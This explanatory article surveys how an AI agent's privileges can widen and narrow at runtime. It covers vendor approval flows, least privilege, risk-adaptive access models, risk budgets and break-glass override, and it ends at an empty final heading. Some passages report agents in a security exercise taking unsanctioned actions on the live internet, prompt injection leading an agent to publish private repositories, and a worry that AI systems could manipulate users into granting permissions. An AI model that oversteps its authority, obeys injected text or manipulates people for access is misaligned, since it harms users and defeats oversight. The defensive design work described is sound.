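# Adjusting an AI agent's privileges at runtime as operational risk changes

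## What it means to change an agent's access while it works

Access control is the part of computer security that determines which people and programs may perform which operations on which resources. It applies to AI agents, which are language models that have tools and credentials and choose their own actions toward a goal, just as it applies to other programs. Before an agent can read a customer database or restart a server, a system must check that it has permission. A privilege is permission to perform one kind of operation on one resource, such as writing to a particular code repository. An agent's privilege scope is the set of all privileges it can exercise at a given moment, directly or through its tools. Many companies fix this scope when they deploy the agent. They could instead expand and shrink it while the agent works, as the task changes or signs of an attack appear, but they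 would then have to decide when to change it and who or what should oversee the changes.

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder give the classic picture of access control: a wall around each object worth protecting, with a door in the wall and a guard at the door. The guard must know who may enter and be able to identify visitors reliably. Authentication establishes who is asking, and authorisation establishes whether they may take a particular action. An agent may hold a valid token and still lack the authority to act for this person on this task, as Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*. Two of Saltzer and Schroeder's design rules are especially important when access can change. The system must check every access to every object, and if it stores the result of a check,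 it must update that result when permissions change. It must also refuse access by default and grant it only when there is a positive reason to.

With an agent, more parties are involved between a user's request and the resulting operation. Surapani and colleagues distinguish the human user, the organisation that deploys the agent, the main agent, any sub-agents it starts, and the tool that performs the operation. Along this chain, one component checks the request against a policy and decides whether to allow it, and another, the policy enforcement point, lets the call through or blocks it. The language model should do neither job, because its choice of action is what is being checked. The agent's owner is the person or organisation that sets its limits and answers for its actions.

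### One repair, step by step

AWS DevOps Agent, which investigates failures in the systems of Amazon's cloud customers, could only read those systems until an update on 25 August 2026 let it change them too. Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, tested the new ability on a demonstration application that had lost a network route. The agent found the fault and drafted a plan with one change, which was to create a new route. Takayama told it to go ahead, and the run stopped to wait for approval. According to *ApprovalAction*, a page of AWS's technical documentation, execution pauses when an agent needs approval for such an action and resumes once a decision arrives. After Takayama pressed the approve button, Amazon's system issued temporary credentials that covered only the approved operation and the resources it touched. The agent then created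 the route, and the application recovered.

The agent asked, on the operator's behalf, to perform a single operation, creating a route, on a single resource, the application's network. The operator decided whether to allow this, and Amazon's access system enforced the decision by checking the call against both the policy attached to the temporary credentials and the broader policy the customer had registered for the agent. The agent's ordinary read access was its baseline, the privileges it holds when no task requires more. The temporary credentials were an elevation above that baseline. An elevation is called a lease if it ends at a set time unless someone renews it.

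Takayama also ran into a refusal in another scenario, where the repair meant restoring a deleted firewall rule. The customer's policy allowed that operation, but Amazon had not put it on the list of changes the agent can make. The agent will not delete servers, storage or database tables, or alter the permission boundaries that constrain it, even if the customer's policy allows it and the operator approves. A ceiling is the set of operations that no ordinary approval, risk score or budget can unlock.

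In Microsoft's counterpart, an agent at the "Reader" level that needs to restart a service asks an administrator for authorisation, restarts it with the administrator's credentials, and then returns to its own identity, according to Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent*. Ordinary users cannot give that authorisation. In a longer investigation, the agent reuses the administrator's credentials for every operation within that investigation task, according to Microsoft's *Agent Permissions*. One approval therefore covers a single operation at Amazon but may cover a whole investigation at Microsoft, so saying only that "a person approved it" leaves out how much they approved.

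Whether an agent can make a change can also depend on the rights of the person asking for it. In another example from Microsoft, the agent already has write access to a failing application and has traced the failure to an invalid storage setting. The junior engineer who asks for the fix is not authorized to approve it, so the agent drafts a plan and forwards it.

### Least privilege, and why a fixed set fits badly

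All these arrangements rest on the principle of least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job," mainly because this limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to examine when someone has misused a privilege. The principle has always covered software. *Least-privilege access* (Rijo, 2026) quotes a definition from the US standards body NIST that includes "processes acting on behalf of users."

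Limiting a general-purpose agent to the access its job needs is difficult because the agent, unlike a payroll program, gets a new job every few minutes. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub, the code-hosting service. If the user signs in with an older type of access token, the agent gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository the user can reach. Summarising the open issues of one repository takes two of those tools, both read-only. The next task may be to fix a failed build, which needs write access to the code, and the one after that may concern another repository. The access needed can also change within a task. In the paper's worked example, which uses illustrative numbers, the agent reads code for six minutes to find the fault and needs write access only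 for the six minutes after that.

A fixed list of permitted actions cannot suit every request, because the same action can be right for one request and wrong for another. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied agent skills, the packages of instructions and code that people install to extend an agent. One skill kept a local record of work sessions and drew a chart from it. When a user asked only to see the chart, the skill's instructions also had the agent send the report to an outside Telegram account and collect the computer's network settings and command history. Sending the report would have been legitimate if the user had asked for it. The paper's analysis tool found actions that went beyond what some plausible request required in 6,590 of 68,312 published skills, just under one in ten.

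Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tried to measure how much limiting an agent's access to what its task requires would reduce exposure. The test used an invented company with six departments, 600 written tasks and 15 permissions weighted by severity. Compared with an agent that held all 15 permissions, an agent restricted to its department's role had 27.9% less weighted exposure. Adding a small language model that read each task description and predicted the permissions it required raised the reduction to 84.4%. The larger figure somewhat overstates the benefit because it counts permissions removed by mistake, and in 21% of the test tasks the model withheld at least one permission the task needed. A tight scope set at the start will therefore sometimes leave an agent without a permission it needs, and then either the task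 fails or the scope has to widen midway.

Organisations have mostly avoided that friction by granting too much. Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2023), which drew on more than 500 risk assessments, found that only 1% of granted cloud permissions were used. Over 60% of the accounts, human and software together, had used none of theirs in 90 days. A study of 2.4 million workers, published in March 2026 as Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026) and Cyera's *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026), found that 4% of permissions were used over 90 days. Much of that gap comes from people who never open the application. In most applications only 4 in 100 workers did anything, and those who did used 17% of their permissions. Multiplying those two numbers gives less than 1%, so the 4% figure is best taken as an order of magnitude. All three companies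 sell security products, and Oso concedes that its data come from firms that already take security seriously. An academic paper, *An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025), also suggests that permissions are granted too broadly. It found that 71.2% of the automated workflows examined did not state the permissions they needed, which left them with whatever the default was.

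An unused permission may still be needed, though. The right to restore a database from backup may go unused for years and then be essential when data is lost. Usage counts over 90 days cannot distinguish such a permission from an unnecessary one.

### Narrowing, widening and emergency override

Narrowing takes privileges away because a lease has run out, the task has ended, or someone has decided on revocation, the withdrawal of a privilege before it would have expired. Narrowing can be risky too. Saltzer and Schroeder noted that an owner who suddenly realises a file is sensitive may be unwilling to let a current reader finish, but that cutting the reader off at once may badly disrupt the work. An agent that loses its access between stopping a service and restarting it leaves the service down. Narrowing also doesn't undo what has already happened. Parkinson and colleagues note that requests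 already under way complete with the old credential, and that whatever the agent has read stays in its working context after it loses the right to read it.

Widening by rule or approval adds privileges only after a check is passed. The check may be automatic, as in risk-adaptive access control, which NIST's *Risk Adaptive (Adaptable) Access Control* defines as granting access based on a combination of identity, mission need and security risk. Or it may be a step-up approval, an extra check such as a person's consent that applies only to riskier requests. Both repairs described above relied on a step-up approval.

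Break-glass access, named after the glass over a fire alarm, is an emergency override that lets a person bypass a refusal immediately and answer for it afterwards. Its safety therefore depends on the later review. Saltzer and Schroeder were sceptical of the related idea that reliably recording a breach could replace preventing it, because a clever intruder can undo the traces in a computer, unlike the dents in a forced filing cabinet. An override needs a log that its user cannot alter and someone who reads that log.

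However access changes, the power to change it also needs protection. In Saltzer and Schroeder's example, finding out whether a user named O'Hara can read file X also requires checking whether O'Hara can change the file's permissions, and then whether O'Hara can change who may change them. An agent that can edit its own limits can remove them, which is why Amazon doesn't let its agent change permission boundaries.

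### How an agent differs from an employee

Much of access control was designed for human staff, and agents break several of its assumptions, including how fast a user works. Employees leave most spare permissions unused because they work slowly and follow routines, while an agent, by Oso's comparison, can take hundreds of actions a second with no natural stopping point. That rate is a vendor's illustration, but spare access has caused harm in practice. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) describes a cybersecurity exercise that the UK AI Security Institute ran 122 times. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, including an attempt to slip malicious code into a public project. They did not have to escape the test environment because their access exceeded the authority anyone meant to give them.

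Earlier schemes that gave employees a budget for risky access counted on them to use it sparingly, because heavy use made an audit more likely. Parkinson and colleagues observe that an agent "has no fear of audit," so the limit has to be enforced whether or not the agent cooperates.

Agents differ most sharply from people in their exposure to prompt injection, in which content an agent reads contains hidden instructions meant to redirect its actions. Parkinson and colleagues cite a reported case in which text planted in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish what it found. People fall for fraud too, but an agent receives both its instructions and the content it reads as text, through the same channel. Surapani and colleagues class the attack as a way around authorisation, because the agent follows the hidden instructions with the user's authority,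 and a check of only identity and token finds both valid. This particularly undermines widening an agent's access on request, because the request may come from the attacker.

An agent can also keep asking for more access. In a simulation by Parkinson and colleagues, which they say is not an empirical result, a hijacked agent requests access to 30 private repositories, one a minute. A human colleague who did that would attract attention by the third request. If each request produces its own prompt, the approver has to judge every one correctly. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) also raises the worry that highly capable systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting more permissions.

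Some differences favor the agent. Its tasks arrive as text that a program can read, and Noyan thinks this makes agents the first holders of access whose permissions a system can realistically fit to each task. An agent can also weigh the downsides of every request without getting tired, though it is an open question whether it does so reliably.

The evidence on when access should change varies widely in kind. A formal model can prove that an agent never exceeds a limit, provided its assumptions hold, but not that the risk scores fed into it are any good. Published designs show that a mechanism is possible, often without any record of its use. Access logs show how often overrides happen but seldom why they were justified, and incident reports show that a failure can happen but not how often it does. Experiments come closest to showing cause and effect, because researchers can give the same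 agent more or less access, though on artificial tasks. Approval data show how often people say yes, but it takes a separate check to determine whether they should have. Rules and standards set out what organisations ought to do, which is weak evidence of what they do.

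## Formal models that weigh risk against need

In December 2004 JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the US Department of Defense, finished a report, JSR-04-132, on why military and intelligence staff struggled to share information. *JASON Panel Calls for "Radical Change" of Classification System* (Secrecy News, 2004) reports that the panel found some users avoiding the classification system altogether. In Iraq, video from Predator drones was treated as unclassified, and staff protected it with improvised rules. Elsewhere, people gave documents too low a classification to make them easier to carry between meetings. The official rules were so restrictive that staff worked around them, and no one counted the risk this created.

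The panel wanted the country to first decide how much loss it could bear, such as a certain number of secret documents lost per year. That limit has to be above zero, since every operation carries some risk. Information should then be shared more freely until risk reaches "its tolerable maximum (but no higher)".

The panel proposed measuring this flow by charging for access in tokens. One token stood for the risk of letting an average person with a Secret clearance read one document, on screen only, for one day. A printout would require more tokens. The Washington Times (2004) quotes the panel's reasoning that showing a cleared person a document once on a secure terminal is less risky than handing over a paper copy. As Parkinson and colleagues describe the proposal, employees could receive new tokens each year, and someone whose risk factor had risen would need a manager's approval.

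The number of tokens required therefore depends on the document and on who requests access, in what form and for how long. The panel did not provide a way to calculate how many tokens any other kind of access should require.

### Fuzzy Multi-Level Security

In *Fuzzy Multi-Level Security* (2007), Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues from IBM and the Department of Defense offered a way to calculate the risk of granting access. They started from multi-level security, the military scheme in which each person has a clearance level and each document has a sensitivity level and belongs to subject categories. In the classic version, a person may read a document only with a high enough clearance and access to all its categories. Cheng and colleagues interpret this rule as an extreme estimate of risk, which puts the chance of a leak at zero for everyone who passes the test and at one for everyone who fails.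 They note that people with high clearances are in fact behind most leaks of classified information.

They instead define risk as the damage to expect on average:

risk = value of the information × probability of unauthorised disclosure

The value is the damage a leak would do. Sensitivity levels usually differ by orders of magnitude, so the model sets the value at a^o, where o is the document's level and a is 10 in the paper's example. The probability combines P1, the chance that the reader is tempted into leaking the document, with P2, the chance of accidental disclosure.

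P1 comes from a temptation index, T, where s is the reader's clearance level and m is a number above the highest permitted sensitivity level:

T = a^(o − s) / (m − o)

Temptation grows as the document's level rises above the reader's, and the denominator makes it grow faster for the most sensitive documents. As o approaches m, the index goes to infinity. Cheng and colleagues hold that machines should not make access decisions about anything that sensitive, so m acts as a ceiling on what the automated system can grant. An S-shaped curve then turns the index into a probability:

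P1 = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(T − mid)))

Here mid is the temptation at which a leak is as likely as not, and k sets how steeply the curve rises.

For accidental leaks, the organisation estimates Pc, the chance that someone with information in category c lets it slip. It also has a willingness, w, between 0 and 1, to accept that chance from this particular reader. The model takes the worst category:

P2 = the largest value of Pc × (1 − w)

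Willingness rises with the reader's need for information in the category and falls as the document becomes more relevant to that category. Operational need, meaning how much the success of the work depends on the access, therefore lowers the calculated risk. The scheme is "fuzzy" because a person can belong to a category to some degree. The two chances combine as P = P1 + P2 − P1 × P2.

Suppose a reader with clearance 5 asks for a document at level 6, which the classic rule would refuse. With the paper's example settings (a = 10, m = 11, k = 1, mid = 3), T is 10/5 = 2 and P1 is 0.269. Cheng and colleagues give no worked value for P2, so suppose the chance of a slip is 0.2 and the organisation's willingness is 0.5, which makes P2 0.1. The combined probability is then 0.342. Multiplying by the document's value of 1,000,000 gives a risk of about 342,000, in whatever unit of damage the organisation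 uses. Under the same formula, a reader with clearance 4 would almost certainly leak the document, while P1 for a reader with clearance 6 is 0.057.

The organisation compares the result with two limits, a soft boundary and a higher hard boundary. The system allows access below the soft boundary and refuses it above the hard boundary. Between them, it allows access but takes steps to reduce the risk and may draw on the user's personal line of risk credit. If the soft boundary were 100,000 and the hard boundary 500,000, the reader would get the document, and the system would deduct 242,000, the amount above the soft boundary, from the reader's credit.

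Cheng and colleagues group the risk-reducing steps by how they work. Detailed auditing and compulsory review deter misuse. Requiring a secure location, or running the reader's software in isolation, helps prevent leaks. Slowing the output or restricting the reader's later access limits the damage. All of these steps change the conditions of access, because no one can make a person more trustworthy immediately. An owner could isolate or slow down an AI agent in much the same way, but the prospect of an audit would not deter it.

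Under the charging rule above, the organisation's total risk can exceed the sum of everyone's credit, although Cheng and colleagues state that it always stays below that sum. The rule deducts credit only for risk above the soft boundary, so ten requests that each carry a risk of 99,000 use no credit but together add 990,000 to the total. This gap matters more for an agent than for an analyst because an agent can make requests faster. The prototype in System S, an experimental IBM system for analysing large streams of data, avoided the gap. Users stated the most risk they would accept for a query. The system proposed ways of answering it within that limit, then deducted the whole risk of the chosen one from the user's budget.

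System S also kept each exception narrow. When a user received an output above their normal level, the system made a copy with a unique label, which gave no access to other documents at that level. Only people could get these exceptions. Programs inside System S stayed under fixed limits because, in the classic model, a faulty or hostile program may mislabel information and so pass it to the wrong person. An AI agent asks for access as an employee would, but it is also the kind of program that System S kept under fixed limits.

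### McGraw's seven steps

Robert McGraw of the US National Security Agency treated need as a quantity separate from risk. His paper *Risk-Adaptable Access Control (RAdAC)* starts from the premise that commanders in the field already share classified information under poor security when an operation depends on it. They understand the local consequences but seldom the wider ones. Older systems used need only to restrict access, by requiring even a cleared person to show a "need to know". In McGraw's model, need can also justify access that would be denied on risk alone.

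The model has seven steps, though any one request skips some of them:

1. The system estimates the security risk of the request. It produces separate figures for the people, the equipment and the surroundings, along with a combined one.
2. It compares these figures with the levels of risk that policy accepts for the object.
3. If the risk is acceptable, the system checks whether policy also requires proof of need. If it doesn't, the system grants access immediately.
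4. If any figure is unacceptable, the system checks whether policy lets need override that kind of risk under current conditions. If it doesn't, the system refuses.
5. Where need counts, the system assesses it from such things as the requester's role, location or rank. It may also ask another person or an automated service to vouch for the need.
6. It compares the need with what policy demands in this situation, and grants or refuses access.
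7. It records the decision and the reasons for it, then uses them to improve later decisions and to help the information's owners adjust their policy.

At step 4, policy can treat risks differently. For example, it might let an urgent need outweigh the risk from a poorly secured computer but never the risk from an untrustworthy requester. How far need should override risk is less settled. The original description allows conditions in which need wins however severe the risk, as when troops under heavy fire must have a piece of information even if the enemy might get it too. McGraw's later slides, *Risk Adaptable Access Control (RAdAC)* (2009), set a normal risk threshold and a maximum one, and let critical need override risk only between them. The version with a maximum suits an agent better, because without one, an attacker who can make a need look urgent enough would face no limit.

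A crisis can raise both the need for access and the risk of granting it. McGraw observed that a terrorist threat or a cyberattack "could tighten or loosen access rules". If attackers bring down a hospital's network, the staff and software repairing it need more access than usual, but any request for more access is also more likely to come from the attackers. A risk score does not determine whether need or risk should take priority, so the organisation has to decide that in its policy, preferably before the crisis.

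In *An Attribute Based Framework for Risk-Adaptive Access Control Models*, Kandala, Sandhu and Bhamidipati turned McGraw's description into a formal model. The model represents a request as a list of attributes of the user, device, connection, purpose, operation and object. A policy maps each list to "permit" or "deny", and a combining rule determines the result when several policies apply.

Their example policy shows how an organisation can settle the conflict between looser and tighter rules. A person can read a classified document only if their clearance is high enough, the estimated risk is below a limit, and two US alert levels are in the right range. DEFCON, the military alert level, must be at 3, 2 or 1, where 1 is the most severe. INFOCON, the equivalent for attacks on computer networks, must be at 3, 4 or 5, where 5 is normal. A military crisis can therefore make the document available,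 but a serious cyberattack blocks access even during a war, because the policy requires both alert conditions. Joining those conditions with "or" instead of "and" would allow access in that case, and either version is valid in the formal model. The owner of an agent could also loosen some privileges and tighten others, for example by letting agents read more logs during an attack while blocking them from sending anything outside the company.

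These models mostly describe a decision made before access begins. *A Framework for Risk-Aware Role Based Access Control*, by Bijon, Krishnan and Sandhu, presents a model in which the risk threshold can change during a session. It builds on role-based access control, in which people receive permissions through roles such as "teller" or "manager". Each permission has a risk value, a role's risk is the sum of its permissions' values, and the total risk of the roles active in a session must stay below the session's threshold. If monitoring detects abnormal behaviour, the system lowers the threshold and switches off roles until the total fits again. With a threshold of 10, a user could have roles worth 6 and 3 active, but would lose at least the larger one if the threshold fell to 5. The threshold can also rise when the estimated risk is low. This is close to what an agent's owner would want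 at runtime, provided the monitoring detects the problem before the damage is done.

### Markets and expiring budgets

A cap on total risk doesn't settle how to divide that risk among employees. Cheng and colleagues suggested using a market. The organisation would issue a limited number of risk units and give each employee some units and some internal currency. A fund manager who expected risky access to confidential data to be worthwhile could buy units from colleagues who had no good use for theirs. Managers would periodically score each employee's contribution and pay for it in the internal currency, which might be convertible into real money so that employees took it seriously. The price of a unit would reflect what employees know about where risk is worth taking, which a central security office can't easily find out.

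Molloy, Cheng and Rohatgi regarded where to take risk, and how much, as central open problems for risk-based access control. Their paper *Trading in Risk* (2008) developed the 2007 proposal by also using the market to determine the organisation's risk tolerance, which the earlier proposal had left to the organisation. Such a market influences people because they want the money. An AI agent has no salary, so its designers would have to make it prefer to save its budget when choosing actions, as Parkinson and colleagues note.

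*Budget-aware role based access control* (Salim, Reid and colleagues, 2013) addresses settings such as healthcare, where a security administrator can't foresee every patient a doctor will need to treat. A fixed set of roles therefore sometimes refuses legitimate requests, and people with the right role may also misuse it, by accident or on purpose. In the paper's model, users spend a budget on permissions, and any unspent budget expires at the end of each round.

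In the model, using a permission outside one's normal role is called escalation, and a multiplier raises its price. In an invented example, opening a record normally costs 4 units and the multiplier is 3, so a doctor without the usual role pays 12. Where separation-of-duty rules forbid the access, the multiplier is infinite, so no budget is large enough to pay for it. These rules stop one person from holding two conflicting powers, such as requesting a payment and approving it. More powerful roles also cost more to use, which gives people a reason to choose the least powerful role that will do the job.

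Unlike the credit line in Fuzzy Multi-Level Security, this budget is also drawn on by ordinary use, so a long run of small accesses eventually uses it up. Anyone who runs out is flagged for audit, and the organisation can recalibrate budgets that turn out to be wrong. The budget thus limits how much priced access someone can take in one round.

### Whether the numbers can bear the weight

Cheng and colleagues concede that their probabilities are guesses, but argue that every access policy is a guess, including one that can only allow or refuse access. They require a consistent ordering, in which accesses that look more likely to lead to misuse get higher probabilities. The organisation can then adjust the figures with experience. But an ordering isn't enough to place the boundaries or set the prices, as the worked request shows. With the same reader and document, changing the setting called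 mid from 3 to 2 raises the estimated risk from 342,000 to 550,000, and the system refuses the request. Changing it to 4 lowers the risk to about 207,000, and the reader pays less than half as much as at 3.

The example settings have other odd effects. The curve never puts the probability of a leak below 4.7%, even for the most trusted person reading the least sensitive document. A reader with clearance 10 who opens a document at level 9, which the classic rule allows, carries a risk of about 50 million because the document is so valuable, roughly 145 times the risk of the request that the classic rule refused. If every document had the same pair of boundaries, a hard boundary of 500,000 would therefore lock the most senior readers out of files they are cleared to see. Separate boundaries for each level would fix this, but someone would have to choose those numbers too.

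An average can also hide the size of the worst case. The reader in the example is charged 242,000 for access to a document, but if the document were lost, it would be a loss of 1,000,000. Over thousands of unrelated requests, the charges might roughly match the losses if the probabilities were right. Cheng and colleagues suggested also considering the variance of the loss. The problem is worse for agents because their failures may be related. A hundred copies of the same agent could all fail together after reading the same malicious web page. P1 is also the wrong kind of estimate for an agent because it measures a person's temptation against their clearance, whereas an agent's chance of leaking a file depends heavily on its exposure to prompt injection.

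No one had a sound method for setting the size of the budget either. *Optimal budget allocation in budget-based access control* notes that earlier research focused on how to build budgets into access rules and neglected how large they should be, or whether an optimal size exists. According to Parkinson and colleagues, Salim and colleagues likewise found that having to assign a cost to every task was a barrier. A budget caps total spending whatever the prices, and it also does so in elastic least privilege, the scheme Parkinson and colleagues propose for agents. How much harm the cap prevents depends on how well the prices reflect that harm.

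Budgets also change people's behaviour in unintended ways. Salim and colleagues asked whether users would spend whatever remained before the end of a round to avoid losing it, as departments do near the end of a financial year. If unspent units carried over, a patient insider could save them for one large theft. Shorter rounds reduce both problems. A computer can refill an agent's budget every minute, though a person would find such short rounds tiresome to track.

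A more serious worry is that budgets will lead people to avoid access they need. Debin Liu and colleagues proposed a budget scheme in 2010 that punished employees who ran out. In 2012, Liu and a partly different group published *Beyond Risk-Based Access Control*, which Parkinson and colleagues cite for the criticism that budgets discourage necessary access. This is plausible because a nurse who checks an unfamiliar patient's allergies uses up some of a personal budget, while the benefit goes to the patient and the hospital. A market adds to the pressure, because a nurse who doesn't check can sell the unit. Parkinson and colleagues propose that a request exceeding an agent's budget go to the owner instead of failing, which helps only if the owner answers in time.

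All of these schemes also depend on reliable information. Kandala and colleagues attach a level of assurance to each attribute, so the system can give less weight to claims from weak sources. But their model also lets users state their own purpose, such as emergency treatment. A prompt injection could make an agent claim such a purpose, so the same attack would create both the danger and the apparent need. The owner would have to establish need from something the agent can't write, such as an incident ticket that a person opened. Attackers may target even a well-protected score, and Cheng and colleagues warned that their own system could attract them.

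Reacting to a warning takes time too. *Risk-based access control systems built on fuzzy inferences* notes that a malicious user could do damage before anyone acts to limit it, and questions whether risk can be calculated fast enough for a large system. McGraw thought nearly all decisions would have to be instantaneous.

### Prototypes and the obstacles to wider use

The implementations that their builders documented were prototypes. Besides System S, the National Security Agency built one to test McGraw's idea. Gregory and Loscocco describe it in *Using the Flask Security Architecture to Facilitate Risk Adaptable Access Controls*. It served documents to other computers under one of several prewritten security policies, which an administrator changed manually by turning an on-screen "risk knob". The prototype showed that a network could switch safely between policies and withdraw documents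 it had already released. It did not calculate risk, which Gregory and Loscocco left outside their project.

The formal work that followed also left out the calculation of risk. Kandala and colleagues excluded it from their model, and Bijon and colleagues assumed that the risk values were already available. McGraw had expected the full model in 2016 or later, once researchers had solved a long list of problems. In 2009 these still included calculating the risk of each decision in real time, determining need, and measuring trust in people by anything other than a security clearance. The system would also need current data on every user, computer and location, and a way to turn officials' intentions into rules a machine could apply.

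McGraw also expected resistance from officials, and imagined them responding "That's illegal!" to the idea of giving uncleared people classified information. Secrecy News pointed out that the earlier JASON report did not analyse the obstacles to adopting a new system, or consider how the existing one served the interests of the agencies that ran it.

Withdrawing access was the hardest technical problem. On an ordinary computer, a user can print, copy or forward a document, and the system can't get it back. Gregory and Loscocco solved this by giving readers a program that could only display documents. If the program had been able to save a document to a database, they explained, withdrawing access later would have meant deleting the document from that database and from every application that had used it. An AI agent can't work under this restriction because it has to combine what it reads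 with other information and act on the result.

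## Formal models of emergency override

Risk-adaptive access control requires someone to decide beforehand which needs can outweigh which risks, but an emergency is often a case that nobody considered. Povey (1999) gives an example in *Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix*. An employee with a deadline comes in early to print a project proposal and finds that someone has changed the printer's configuration file. The system administrator can't be found. A sensible policy would not normally let this employee edit the file, but that morning a refusal means missing the deadline. Povey complains that security systems exist to limit the risk of granting access but rarely consider the risk of refusing it.

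Refusing access can also weaken security, because people work around refusals. The JASON panel saw this with classified documents. A research abstract quoted in *Laissez-Faire Access Control* says the same of file systems, where people who can't reliably share files find other ways to share them, which rarely offer the same confidentiality or audit trail. *Dynamic, Flexible, and Optimistic Access Control* (Peisert and Bishop, 2010) compares too little access to a denial-of-service attack on people trying to do their jobs.

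The case for break-glass access is that nobody can foresee every emergency when writing a policy, and that wrongly refusing access can do more harm than wrongly granting it if someone later traces and repairs the mistake.

### Povey's optimistic security

Povey calls an action legitimate if the policy explicitly allows it and dangerous if the policy explicitly forbids it. Questionable actions fall in between. They may be proper but need privileges the user doesn't normally have. Unix, the operating system Povey worked on, offered two ways to perform them. The user could ask an administrator, who might be busy or absent, or run a program that an administrator had set up in advance with extra privileges. Such programs help only with needs that someone foresaw, and many run with full access to the computer.

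Under Povey's alternative, optimistic security, the system assumes that most requests are proper and allows anything that isn't dangerous. An administrator reviews the questionable actions afterwards and reverses any that were wrong. This requires three things:

- **Accountability:** the system knows which user performed each action.
- **Auditability:** a log holds enough detail to reconstruct what happened.
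- **Recoverability:** every permitted action has a compensating action that returns the data to a valid state.

Povey turns these conditions into rules. An administrator decides which users may run which operations, and the system runs an operation only if someone has certified its compensating action. Each operation must record what it did and how to reverse it in an append-only log. Povey's prototype, tudo, enforced these rules on Solaris, a version of Unix, by intercepting programs' system calls, and it could undo the programs' changes to files.

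Povey gives no formula for when this is worthwhile, but the reasoning amounts to a comparison of costs. Let q be the share of override requests that are improper, D the cost of refusing a proper request, and R the cost of tracing and repairing an improper one. Allowing overrides pays off when

(1 − q) × D > q × R

If one request in 100 is improper, overrides are worthwhile as long as repairing the damage from an improper request costs less than 99 times as much as refusing a proper one. If the damage can't be repaired, all of it counts as the cost of repair. Povey thought accounting systems would fail this kind of test because of the risk of fraud, while collaborative, urgent work such as healthcare might pass it.

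### Building the override into the policy

Hospitals and companies first implemented break-glass access with special accounts. *Extending Access Control Models with Break-glass* (Brucker and Petritsch, 2009) describes the usual procedure. Administrators create powerful accounts in advance and store the passwords where staff can reach them in an emergency, such as in a sealed envelope or a glass cabinet. They monitor the accounts and clean up after each use. Anyone who opens the envelope, including a thief, gets all of the account's privileges. Later models put the override into the access policy, so it can apply to a single permission.

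Rissanen and colleagues supplemented the answers "permit" and "deny" with a refusal that the user can override to gain access. The user decides whether to go ahead, and someone in authority audits the access. A related technique searches the policy for someone authorized to approve the override. A plain "deny" remains final, so the policy's author decides which refusals no one can override.

Brucker and Petritsch use emergency levels, each of which is a complete policy that allows everything the regular policy allows, and more. A separate policy determines who can switch levels on and off while the system runs. When a request arrives, the system tries the regular policy first and then the active emergency levels, starting with the least permissive. It applies the first policy that permits the request, along with any obligations attached to it, such as detailed logging or a confirmation from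 the user. If the system can't carry out an obligation, it must refuse the request.

In their medical example, patients can normally change or delete only their own records, and an emergency level lets every user read any record. That level doesn't let anyone change another person's record, and a final rule denies anything that no active policy permits. But the definition of an emergency level also allows for one that permits everything. The model therefore has no built-in limit on emergency access, and the owner has to set one by leaving certain operations out of every level.

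*How to securely break into RBAC* (Ferreira, Chadwick and colleagues, 2009) adds emergency override to role-based access control by making "break the glass" a possible decision alongside "grant" and "deny". *Modelling Access Control for Healthcare Information Systems* (Ferreira, 2010) gives the full model, in which a policy names the roles that may break the glass for a particular operation on a particular resource. The system denies requests from roles that have neither ordinary access nor permission to break the glass. In one example, when a user breaks the glass, the system must notify a manager, write to the audit trail and restore the glass after 30 minutes. The glass can also be restored after a set number of accesses or by an authorised person. In a prototype that protected confidential student records, professors had ordinary access, lecturers could break the glass, and students could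 do neither.

In Ferreira's break-the-glass model, one person's override can open a resource to others. Ferreira and Lenzini object in *Comparing and Integrating Break-the-Glass and Delegation* that colleagues with the same role could then use the resource without any obligations, which invites abuse. In their version, the system does not track whether someone has already overridden the restriction, so each user who lacks permission must override it personally.

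### One override, traced

The following rule combines Brucker and Petritsch's medical example with Ferreira's time limit:

```
when a user asks to perform an operation on a patient's record:
    if the regular policy permits it:
        allow it
    else if the operation is not "read":
        refuse
    else if the emergency level is off, or the user is not clinical staff:
        refuse
    else:
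        explain the refusal and the consequences of overriding it
        if the user does not confirm and give a reason:
            refuse
        else if the system cannot log the override and alert a supervisor:
            refuse
        else:
            let this user read this record for 30 minutes
```

Suppose a motorway crash fills a hospital's emergency department, and the manager on duty switches on the emergency level. A nurse from another ward asks to read the record of an unconscious patient. The regular policy doesn't permit this, but the nurse can override it because the request is to read, the emergency level is on, and the nurse is clinical staff. The system shows a warning that the record is normally off limits and that a supervisor will review the override. The nurse confirms and types "unconscious, need to check allergies". The system logs the override, alerts the supervisor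 and opens the record for 30 minutes.

If the nurse then tries to correct a mistake in the medication list, the system refuses because the override never covers changes. It would also have refused the original request if the log had been unavailable. This guarantees the supervisor a record to review, but it also means a crashed log server can keep a nurse from seeing a patient's allergies.

The rule's third condition has a weakness. The emergency level may be off because there is no emergency, or because the manager hasn't had time to switch it on. Marinovic, Dulay and Sloman (2014) point out that earlier break-glass languages treat missing evidence of an emergency as proof that there is none. Their policy language, Rumpole, uses a logic that can represent gaps and conflicts in what the system knows, as well as what is true or false. A hospital could use Rumpole to refuse an override when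 it knows there is no emergency, but allow one with a shorter time limit when it doesn't know or when two sources disagree.

As in the other models, a Rumpole user must accept obligations and meet the conditions for an override. Marinovic and colleagues wanted to avoid both a fixed list of emergencies, which will be incomplete, and unlimited overrides for selected people. The policy's author still has to decide how much uncertainty is acceptable. Override is possible for any operation unless the author writes conditions that rule it out.

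### When the requester is an agent

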